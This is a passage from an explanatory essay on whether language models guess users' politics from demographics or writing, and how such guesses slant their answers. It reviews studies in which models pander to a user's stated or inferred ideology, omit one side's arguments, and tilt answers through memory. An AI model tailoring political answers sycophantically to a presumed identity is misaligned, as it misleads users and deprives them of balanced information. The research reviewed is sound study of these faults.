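Without a survey of people like the electrician, a guesser can try to estimate the answer from broader groups using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation is simplest with odds. The guesser starts with the odds that a randomly chosen voter is a Republican and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue, which is how many times as common the cue is among Republican voters as among Democratic ones.

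In Pew's figures for 2024, the country as a whole voted for Trump by 50 to 48, which gives starting odds of 1.04. Men voted for him by 55 to 43, or odds of 1.28, so the ratio for "man" is 1.28 divided by 1.04, or 1.23. The ratio for "Catholic" is also 1.23. For "no degree" it is 1.28, and for "rural" it is 2.28. Multiplying everything together gives:

1.04 × 1.23 × 1.23 × 1.28 × 2.28 ≈ 4.6

Odds of 4.6 to 1 are a probability of about 82%. By this calculation, a rural Catholic man without a degree is about as likely as a white evangelical to have voted for Trump, although three of the four cues alone are barely better than a coin toss.

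The multiplication is valid only if the cues are unrelated among each party's voters, and these two are related. Part of the reason rural areas vote Republican is that fewer graduates live there, so counting both "rural" and "no degree" counts some of the same evidence twice. Suppose there are 100 Republican voters, of whom 40 are rural and 60 have no degree, and 100 Democratic voters, of whom 20 are rural and 40 have no degree. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, and multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. But if none of the rural voters has a degree, then 40 Republicans and 20 Democrats fit both descriptions, and the true figure is 67%, the same as for "rural" alone.

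A cue can even support the opposite guess once the guesser knows other facts about the person. Catholics were more Republican than the country as a whole in 2024, so the calculation counts the parish as evidence of support for Trump. But Protestants were even more Republican, at 62%, so in a mostly Protestant small town, learning that someone is Catholic might be a reason to lower the estimated chance that they support him.

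Multiplying the ratios for separate cues can understate the chance that a guess is right. White people without degrees made up 51% of Trump's voters and 29% of Harris's, which gives a 65% chance that such a voter chose Trump. Multiplying the ratios for "white" and "no degree" gives slightly less, about 63%. Those two cues are barely correlated among Trump's voters, and having no degree is a stronger sign of Republican voting among white people than among voters in general. Multiplying is more likely to overstate the chance when the cues tend to go together, as working in a trade, living in a small town and having no degree do.

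The result also depends on the year of the data. The Voter Poll's margins by education imply that Democrats led by roughly 10 points nationally in 2026. Repeating the multiplication from that starting point, with the 2026 figures for the same four groups, gives about 70%. An assistant still using the 2024 numbers would have been about 12 points too confident, even before allowing for the overlap.

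## Whether language models guess accurately or stereotype

Demographics alone predict an American's vote correctly about two times in three, so a language model given the same cues is unlikely to do much better. It could do worse in ways that its overall results may not show. Suppose that 55% of Catholics and 45% of everyone else favour a tariff. A model could guess individuals' answers badly. It could be poorly calibrated and state 95% confidence that a particular Catholic is in favour. It could exaggerate the gap between the groups, with 80% of its simulated Catholics in favour and 20% of everyone else. Or it could understate the variety within a group, so that all its simulated Catholics give the same answer for the same reason.

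If the two groups are the same size, the model with the exaggerated gap still gets total support right, at 50%, so a study that checks only the totals would miss the stereotype.

### How far people exaggerate

People are a natural benchmark for language models, and they guess badly. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a March 2015 survey in which 1,000 Americans estimated what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party.

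| Group | Average guess | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Democrats in a union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 40.4% | 35.7% |
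| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1% | 21.3% |

On average, people overestimated these shares by 342%. Much of that comes from overestimating the share of Republicans who are rich, and without that group the average is closer to 160%. People exaggerated about their own party too, but less. Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups by 214%, compared with 306% for Republicans.

Ahler and Sood argue that a trait comes to mind when it is much more common inside a group than outside it, even if it is rare in both, and that people then forget how rare it is. People who followed political news most closely made the largest errors for seven of the eight groups, which suggests that news coverage may spread the caricature. Language models are trained on a lot of similar material about the parties, so they could plausibly make the same errors.

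The study's results shouldn't be used as a benchmark for models, however, because participants estimated what share of Republicans are rich, while an assistant guessing a user's politics needs to know what share of rich people are Republicans. Someone who greatly overestimates the number of rich people could get the first share wrong and the second right.

### Models that answer as somebody else

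To test models, researchers describe a real survey respondent, ask the model to answer as that person, and compare its answers with the respondent's own. Argyle and colleagues popularized the approach in 2023. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of American respondents and found that the answers from these "silicon samples" varied with demographics much as people's did.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results when they had ChatGPT play respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election surveys. It matched average opinion, but its answers varied too little and it exaggerated partisans' feelings about the two sides. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* that nearly half of the statistical links between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from the real ones, and some ran in the opposite direction.

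In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, guess the votes of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies. For 2020, Claude was right about 85% of them and Llama about 86%, while Kim and Zilinsky's best demographic model reached only about 66% for the same election in the same survey. The language models' profiles gave each person's ideology as well as their race, gender, age, education and interest in politics. Ideology probably explains most of the lead, because a person's description of themselves as conservative already reveals most of what the models had to guess.

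*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested this by removing parts of the profile and measuring the distance between the model's spread of answers and the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. With full profiles, GPT-4.1-mini's distance averaged 0.090 over ten questions. It rose to 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology or party, and 0.265 with no profile. The other demographics therefore improved the match, but adding party and ideology improved it more.

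### Too wide a gap

Even when the profile included ideology, Claude exaggerated how much gender and education reveal. In Qi and colleagues' results for 2020, it put the Democratic share about 11 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so the gender gap it predicted was more than three times the real one. It also put the Democratic share about 11 points too low among people with no more than a high-school education, though its estimate for the whole electorate was only 3 points off. The Ohio electrician is probably a man and may have no degree, so both errors would make Claude guess "Republican" too readily.

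Claude guessed the same vote in all five attempts for more than 99% of respondents, so asking again didn't cancel out its mistakes.

When prompts gave only a person's gender, Claude assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other in each of 20 attempts, producing a gap 18 times the real one. Even a model that knew the real figures could produce this result. If 52% of men and 47% of women vote Republican, the best single guess is "Republican" for every man and "Democrat" for every woman, which turns a 5-point gap into a 100-point one. The experiment shows how the gap grows when someone treats best guesses about individuals as a description of the group.

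A better test of the model's judgment is to remove one fact from the full profile. Without gender, Claude's largest error for either gender fell from 10.7 points to 6.2, and its accuracy barely changed. Without education, its largest error for any education group fell from 10.9 points to 3.9. Claude had evidently been giving both facts too much weight, because including them increased its errors about the groups without noticeably improving its guesses about individuals.

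Race was different, because without it Claude underestimated the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points, compared with an error of less than a point when race was included. Deleting every demographic fact would therefore not make a simulated electorate fairer. An instruction to avoid under-representing the preferences of a voter's racial community did not make it fairer either. For Native Americans in 2020, the instruction increased Claude's error from about 12 points to 26, though that group had only 89 people. The instruction implies that a racial group has a shared preference, which may have encouraged the stereotype it was meant to prevent.

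### Does the model add anything to a table?

A model that plays survey respondents ought to predict their answers better than a simple table of how people with the same characteristics usually answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built such a table from half of a survey's respondents, then tested it and four models on the other half. The table had an advantage because it used real answers from the same survey, while the models relied on their training.

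On ten questions about American attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time. No model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat the table, though the best tied with it. A standard logistic regression reached 62%. The profiles included party and political views, so the models had more information than an assistant that knows only a user's parish and trade.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explains. In the tariff example, if the groups are equally large, religion explains 1% of the variation in real opinion but 36% in the model with the exaggerated gap. In the actual results, Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. This measure magnifies exaggeration because it rises with the square of the gap. The models' gaps themselves were typically two to four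 times too wide.

That result strengthens the equal-answer view's objection to using stated politics, because the models had each person's political views and still made wrong inferences from them.

The frontier models exaggerated at least as much as the small Llama model, and often more. A more capable model may be better at reproducing an association that its training text overstates.

### Too little variety

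Besides exaggerating the gaps between groups, a model can flatten each group by making its members look too alike. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for flattening by comparing four models with 3,200 people. The models answered open questions as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some of the people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

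For nearly every group, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered three. On political questions, the models' portrayals of women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision also tended to resemble outsiders' imitations of those groups more than the groups' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while portraying a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

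Wang and colleagues trace both faults to training. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so when a passage mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's most common view over its rarer ones. Prompting with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to what Black participants wrote than prompting with the label "Black man" did. When the randomness of GPT-4's output was turned up, the text became incoherent before it was as varied as human answers.

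These models date from mid-2023, and the groups didn't include Catholics or manual workers. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models trained in the same way would share the faults. The 2026 studies support the broader worry about stereotyping, but they used fixed answer options, so they can't show whether a current model would give a different reason for each of 100 Catholic electricians' views on tariffs.

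### Outside the United States

Models are trained on far more text about American politics than about the politics of most other countries, so results from the United States may overstate how accurately they guess elsewhere. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on 16 questions about values in 63 countries, this time without party or ideology in the profiles. The table of typical answers was right 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 25% of the time when giving a single answer. Many of the questions had long scales that made exact matches difficult, but the models also did worse than the table on measures that gave credit for near misses.

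Neruda and colleagues got a more encouraging result in the Czech Republic. They described 3,880 survey respondents to four OpenAI models, in Czech, by age, gender, education, income, employment, place of residence, living standard and interest in politics. The descriptions left out party and political opinions. Each model estimated the probability that the person had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election and the probability that they had chosen each party. The combined estimates came close to the official result.

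A model can get a group's total right with very little information about any one person. For example, it can give everyone in the group a 55% chance of voting for a party, and the total will be right if 55% of them do. Neruda and colleagues explicitly don't assume that their models are accurate about individuals. The models' training data also ran past 2021, so they may have learned the result itself. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of respondents a zero chance of having voted, which is hard to justify from someone's age and income.

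Support for some parties is also harder to infer. ANO, a Czech populist party, draws such a mixed group of voters that political cynicism predicts support for it better than standard demographics do. Von der Heyde and colleagues studied the 2024 European Parliament elections and found that demographic prompts worked poorly overall and unevenly across countries and languages. An assistant that guesses tolerably well in the United States might do much worse in the Czech Republic.

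### What people's writing gives away

An assistant also sees how its users write and what they write about. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much that reveals in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B guess the party of 3,511 Debate.org users from their arguments and of 1,992 Reddit users from their comments. The Debate.org users had named their party on the site. The researchers labelled the Reddit users Republican or Democratic based on upvotes from other members in one of two partisan communities, and removed the comments made in those communities before the models guessed.

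The study reports F1 scores, which reflect both false and missed identifications. With two groups of about equal size, random guessing scores 0.5, and the score is usually close to the share of correct guesses. GPT-4o did modestly better than chance, scoring 0.65 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, where a "text" was everything a user had posted in one community.

Pooling a person's texts helped much more on Reddit than on Debate.org. The best method kept only the guesses in which the model was most confident and took a majority vote among them. For texts on non-political topics, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.61 to 0.80 on Reddit and from 0.62 to 0.69 on Debate.org. The Reddit users had each posted in more than 20 communities on average, so there was plenty of text to pool. A chatbot's memory could offer a similar advantage, because months of questions about cars, health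 and television may include a few remarks that hint at the user's politics.

GPT-4o's guesses were about as good as chance when it reported the lowest confidence, and scored above 0.8 when it reported the highest. This means the model could often distinguish a revealing text from an uninformative one. It doesn't prove the model was calibrated, because a "5" on a five-point confidence scale isn't a probability.

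Some topics reveal a person's politics far more than others. On Debate.org, the pooled score was 0.75 for arguments about politics, 0.74 for religion, 0.70 for science and 0.69 for health, and it was lower for sport, music, fashion and films. The religion score doesn't show that belonging to a church reveals a person's party, because people arguing about religion online are often stating opinions, which the electrician who mentions Mass is not doing.

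The words that went with confident guesses included political terms such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. "Penny", "foods" and "space" were weak clues. Democrats and Republicans used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have relied on the surrounding text and not just on which party used a word more. When Lee and colleagues removed texts that might contain explicit politics from the non-political topics, the scores dropped little, if at all.

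These results probably overstate what an assistant could infer about an average user. The people in the study had stated their party affiliation or won approval in a partisan community, and the models only had to choose between two parties. People who don't care about politics presumably leave fewer clues. People also have less room to reveal an outlook when asking for help with a breaker panel than when arguing with a stranger. But GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may detect clues that it missed.

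### Guesses from nothing

Models can also guess when a text contains no clues. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel et al., 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked for the gender, race, income, education and location of each question's writer. A careful reader would decline to answer, but GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time.

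The models mostly guessed that the person was a well-educated, high-income white man living in a city. Asked about someone who wanted advice before a cruise, one model answered "white", because white people take more cruises, and "female", because it associated women with planning ahead. Base rates can explain choosing "white" over "Black" in the United States, but not a strong preference for "male", since about half of all people are women.

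The prompt invited this behaviour. It told the models to look for clues and listed two options for each characteristic, without an "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and warned against stereotypes, most of the guesses about gender and race disappeared, though some models still guessed that the writer was well educated. The first result therefore shows what models say under pressure to guess, and not how often they silently form a picture of the user. (What such a picture does to an answer is a separate question.)

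The audit didn't cover politics, and the typical asker the models assume has no obvious party, because in 2024 men and white voters leaned Republican while graduates leaned Democratic. A model that starts from that assumption could still misjudge the small-town electrician.

GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, even without the "unknown" option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed less than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. Panda and colleagues conclude that caution depends more on how developers train a model than on its size. If so, companies can reduce unfounded guesses by changing how they train models, without waiting for models that know more about people.

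### Weak cues and too much confidence

A model that guesses wrongly may have had too little evidence or given that evidence too much weight. The Brier score helps distinguish the two. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better.

In 2026, 64% of white men without degrees voted Republican. An assistant that gives each of them a 64% chance of having done so has an average squared error of 0.23. If it says 95% instead, the error rises to 0.33. Most of that error comes from the weak cue, and no model can remove that part without learning more about each person. Overconfidence adds the other 0.10, enough to make the assistant less accurate than if it had said 50% for everyone, which would give an error of 0.25.

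When Chen and colleagues asked current models for a probability for every possible answer, the models came much closer to the real spread of American opinion than when they had to pick one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brier score was 0.52, against 0.50 for the table of typical answers. (Lower is better, and this version of the score runs higher because it adds up the errors on every option.) Much of the error seems to come from turning a modest probability into a definite answer. But even when asked for probabilities, the models still exaggerated how closely people's opinions follow their identities.

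An assistant rarely has to announce a probability, so a user may not notice when it treats a likely guess as a certain one.

Demographic guessing is harder to justify when an assistant can infer politics from text. If it needs to estimate someone's politics and has months of their writing, knowing their parish will probably add little. The writing can also correct a stereotype, for example by showing that a Catholic electrician is a union Democrat. But inferences from text can rely on stereotypes too. An assistant may take liking Taylor Swift as a sign that someone is a Democrat, though plenty of Republicans like her, and the political meaning of a word such as "Tesla" can change within a few years.

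It is also more intrusive. The electrician can choose not to mention Mass, but can hardly use an assistant without writing to it, and is unlikely to know which remark about cars or music revealed their politics. Pooling messages makes this worse, because a user might judge each one harmless and yet reveal a party over a year. At a score of 0.80, the assistant would still be wrong about roughly one partisan in five.

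## How a presumed political identity changes the answers

A guess about how the Ohio electrician votes matters to the electrician only if it changes the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question many times while varying the information it has about the user. Some tell the model that the user is on the right, while others give it weeks of real conversation. Nearly all of these cues reveal something about the user's politics. Few studies vary only the kind of fact the electrician has mentioned, so evidence that models adapt to a user's "identity" often shows only that they adapt to stated politics.

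### Telling the model which side the user is on

The most direct cue to a user's politics is the political side they identify with. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics and had them rate how far they agreed with each, first with no information about the user, then for a user who identified with the left, and then for one who identified with the right. All 21 shifted their answers towards the user's side. With no information about the user, 20 leaned at least slightly left, but most leaned right when the user identified with the right.

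Most models also shifted their answers more for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) report a similar asymmetry in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Soares and colleagues suggest a possible explanation they can't rule out, that the models were initially less likely to accept the right-leaning statements and so had more room to move.

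The shifts were largest on the economy and public security and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. The models rated statements on a five-point scale instead of writing answers, so the results can't show what facts an ordinary reply would leave out. They therefore don't support the claim by La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, that the models omitted facts that conflicted with the user's views.

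In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile of the user that combined demographics with politics. Each profile was based on one of nine groups in the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of Americans, which runs from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The profile for Faith and Flag Conservatives, for example, describes a mostly white, older group aligned with the Republicans. Each model then wrote up to 200 words of opinion on a news item about one of 450 policy dilemmas. Each item contained evidence for both sides, for example that air-quality rules had brought new investment in renewable energy but raised manufacturers' costs.

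Although the user expressed no opinion, all 13 models shifted their answers towards the side the profile suggested. A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, both Chinese, moved by up to 9 points for right-leaning profiles and 7 for left-leaning ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2 moved least, with under 5 points between their answers to right-leaning and left-leaning profiles.

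In another condition, the user argued for one side in the first person and gave no clue to their identity. Now Llama and Mistral were among the most easily swayed, with gaps of 10.3 and 8.3 points between the answers to left-wing and right-wing users, while Kimi moved away from whatever the user had argued. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to a profile and susceptibility to an opinion had a rank correlation of −0.76. (At −1, the model most swayed by one would be the least swayed by the other, and so on down the list.)

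Thirteen models are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but they are enough to show that a model can pass a test for one weakness and still be badly affected by the other. OpenAI's political bias evaluation varies the slant of the question but not the person asking, so a model like Kimi might do well on it.

A user's profile can outweigh what the user says. When a user with a "Committed Conservative" profile argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. If the electrician had argued for stronger unions, such a model might still have answered as if the electrician were conservative.

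The judges also noted how each answer favoured a side:

| What the judges flagged | No cue | Profile only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer treats one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| The answer leaves out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that a slant based on identity is harder to notice, because the answers are slanted but raise fewer flags. The user has also expressed no preference, so they have no particular reason to suspect flattery. Still, the share of answers that left out one side's case more than doubled. Someone comparing the replies to two different users would probably notice that, but each user normally sees only their own.

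The design probably makes these shifts larger than they would be in ordinary use. The profiles state a political alignment outright, and the prompt tells the model that it is "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A model could reasonably take that as a request to use the background. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *GermanPartiesQA*, about role-playing experiments with German politics. They think models that adjust to a political persona show that people can steer them, not that they are sycophantic. The distinction affects how much to blame the model, but it doesn't help a user who got a conservative answer without asking for one.

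### Demographics without the politics

The best test of purely demographic cues is part of a larger experiment in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 2,700 short biographies that combined a political ideology with a race, gender, age and level of education, and attached them to survey questions on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and climate policy in the United States, Britain and Australia. Because each characteristic varied independently, they could separate the effect of being conservative from the effect of being old.

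Ideology had a large effect. Depending on the model, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. After allowing for the other characteristics, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in a model's answers. Race, gender, age and education each explained less than 2% in every model, and their effects were inconsistent. In the two commercial models that answered often enough to analyse, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, none of these four characteristics explained more than 0.7%.

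This is reassuring, with some reservations. The share of variation a characteristic explains rises with the square of how far it shifts the answers, so one that explains 0.7% could still move Claude's answers about a fifth as far as ideology does. The biographies also stated an ideology, and a model that has been told a user is liberal has less reason to infer their politics from their age. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also didn't vary religion, occupation or home town, the three things the electrician has revealed.

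In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for facts rather than opinions, without stating the user's politics. The users were 100 invented Americans from a dataset that mirrors the US population, each with an age, sex, marital status, education, occupation and other background details. Each model gave every user five facts on each of 15 topics. A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 would mean that everyone got equivalent answers. The models averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

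A score below 1 doesn't prove that a model responds to the user, because models rarely answer the same way twice. The researchers therefore asked each model one question 100 times for one person. By the similarity score, 20 of the 25 models varied more between people than across repeated answers to one person. When the researchers compared which organisations and other named things the answers mentioned, only 14 of the 25 did, which could easily be chance. The comparison also rests on one person and one question, about genetically modified food. Models often seem to adjust their emphasis for different people, but the evidence that they cite different facts is weak.

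The clearest political example is Qwen3-Max's answers to whether the US–Mexico border is secure, some of which began with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. People who got enforcement first were 39 years old on average, and about half were women. Those who got geography first averaged 21, and 64% were women. Neither opening is false, but they make different first impressions, and nobody in either group had mentioned politics. Models were most consistent on the US trade deficit, which suggests that the electrician would at least get much the same statistics as other people on that topic.

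Similarity scores also don't distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 a simpler account of border security, comparing border documents to a library card, and the program counted this as a difference in meaning. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out this weakness in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They apply the criticism to the 2024 election study by Cen and colleagues, which used the same kind of score to show that models react to lines such as "I am Hispanic". Emmenegger and colleagues had people rate how much pairs of answers from that study really differed.

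Models may also infer demographics that users haven't stated. Fu and colleagues cite Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), who found that demographic cues can lead models to personalise their answers according to stereotypes. This is a reason to worry that the electrician's parish and trade could affect the answer, but none of these studies shows that those two details alone slant a current model's account of tariffs.

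### Politics that comes out in conversation

People seldom begin a conversation with a chatbot by describing themselves. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and systems from six companies. The users expressed opinions during small talk that revealed their politics, so the cue was still political. They then asked about one of five topics and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a refusal to take a position as a separate result.

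The systems behaved so differently on abortion that how one behaves is a poor guide to how the others do. GPT took a position with everyone and matched it to the user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused to take one with anyone. Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35% of the time but almost never gave one to anyone else, and its answers didn't lean conservative. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

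Every system agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion were capable of pandering. Five of the six also kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

When some users who had discussed abortion then asked about gun control, Grok accommodated them there too, although they had said nothing about that issue. Proponents of the equal-answer view object to this kind of inference. Such results can go out of date quickly. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

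Longer arguments produce more pandering. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users never named their ideology, but they were instructed to argue for strong opinions and try to convert the chatbot. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting position in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

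*AI Pandering* describes this as adapting to an inferred ideology, and the chatbots did have to infer it. But a user who spends several messages insisting that officials are hiding the truth about vaccines has also stated an opinion on the subject under discussion, so most of the effect could be ordinary sycophancy. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34% of 38 topics when the user asked direct questions and on 95% when the user argued a case. The electrician who asks a single question about tariffs puts much less pressure on the chatbot.

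Even a single question can contain a political cue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 17% of pairs for seven open models and 4% for three commercial ones. This may have little to do with guessing who is asking, since the model may be responding to the claim a loaded term makes. The effect on the user is similar either way. Someone who asks whether tariffs "protect American workers" may get a more favorable answer than someone who asks whether they "tax American shoppers", even if the assistant knows nothing else about either person.

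### What an assistant remembers

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu note that ChatGPT retains users' opinions and preferences through its memory and custom instructions. Real histories are a mixed cue because they also contain demographic details and a lot of conversation about everyday topics such as dinner.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), 38 people used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending about 90 queries each. The researchers then used these histories to generate new answers on personal and political matters. The model tended to be more agreeable when it had a history to draw on, but it became more likely to mirror a person's outlook only when it could infer that outlook accurately.

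If that result holds for newer models, they will mirror users' politics more as they get better at guessing them. A model can mirror the electrician's politics only if it can tell how the electrician votes. It could infer that from a year of messages, and the electrician would be unlikely to know that its answers had changed.

The most realistic evidence comes from a study by the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. They told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Any information ChatGPT had about them came from their own use of it, so the cue was mixed and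 differed from person to person.

The questions covered where Senate candidates stood on issues such as corporate corruption, what the current administration had done, how to vote, and local election news. One was how the tariffs had affected the country. In another, the user told ChatGPT that they cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to vote for.

Each account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and setting stay the same, so asking only once per setting could have led the researchers to mistake random variation for personalisation. Asking twice let them measure that variation and subtract it. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on.

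The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting differences in either direction. Turning memory on also moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, with Democrats getting slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones.

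The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation on how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone did not differ substantially. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, which changes their substance and not only their form. For the electrician, it might mean an extra sentence about reopened factories and one fewer about the price of appliances.

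The results are preliminary, and the Center says the numbers may change. The shift towards the user's party is also less statistically certain than the overall difference. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III of MIT are also studying the answers voters get from chatbots. They told the *New York Times* that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

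### Why the laboratory effects are so much larger

In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberals and conservatives were 0.68 points apart, a shift of about 0.34 points towards each group. That is between 8% and 9% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5. The Princeton shift towards the user's party was about 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3, or between 1% and 2% of the range. Relative to the range of its scale, the first shift is roughly six times as large, but the comparison is loose because one scale measures the position a model takes and the other measures the slant of its information.

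The strength of the cue is probably one reason. An experimenter states the user's politics just before the question, and often says nothing else about the person. A real account may contain little political information, such as one complaint about petrol prices among recipes and spreadsheets. ChatGPT may not have been able to infer how some of the 160 participants voted, and including them would pull the average towards zero.

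Wrong guesses would lower the average shift further. Suppose ChatGPT guessed every participant's party, was right about 70% of them, and slanted each answer by the same amount towards the party it had guessed. To produce an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards people's real party, it would have to slant each answer by 0.25 standard deviations, because the 30% of answers slanted the wrong way would cancel out much of the effect of the rest. A small average can therefore hide larger effects on individuals, including some who get an answer slanted towards a party they oppose.

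The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Soares and colleagues had models rate political statements, Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion, and Timoneda's users pressed twice for a direct answer. The Princeton participants mostly asked for information, and a list of where candidates stand on corruption leaves limited room for slant. Written answers are not always safer, though. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms usually mattered more in multiple-choice questions, but loaded premises usually mattered more in written answers.

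Many experiments also use a model through a programming interface, which bypasses much of what a company adds to its product, including instructions on how to handle politics. The Center therefore ran its audit on real accounts. The companies' additions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT still mirrored users on abortion in Timoneda's conversations.

The Princeton figure may also understate personalisation in general, because the audit measures only what memory adds. With memory off, a model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location. If ChatGPT tilted its answers based on those details, it would have done so in both settings, and the effect would not show up in the comparison.

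The audit is therefore a better guide to what ChatGPT users were getting in November 2026, while the laboratory results better indicate what a model may do once it is confident about who is asking. The two sets of results could become more alike, because OpenAI now has ChatGPT continually update a general profile of each user, and a fuller profile would look more like those in the experiments.

### How much harm follows

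A tenth of a standard deviation is a small change to an answer, and its effect on the reader is presumably even smaller. The closest evidence on small, hidden slants comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

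The contrast suggests that a slant has little effect on people who come across it occasionally while doing something else, and that a sustained argument has much more. That is reassuring about the electrician, who asked one question and would get a slightly different emphasis, but less so about the long debates in *AI Pandering*.

Tailoring does not seem to be the main source of an AI's persuasive power either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade, or prompting it to use an effective strategy, increased its persuasiveness more than giving it information about the person did.

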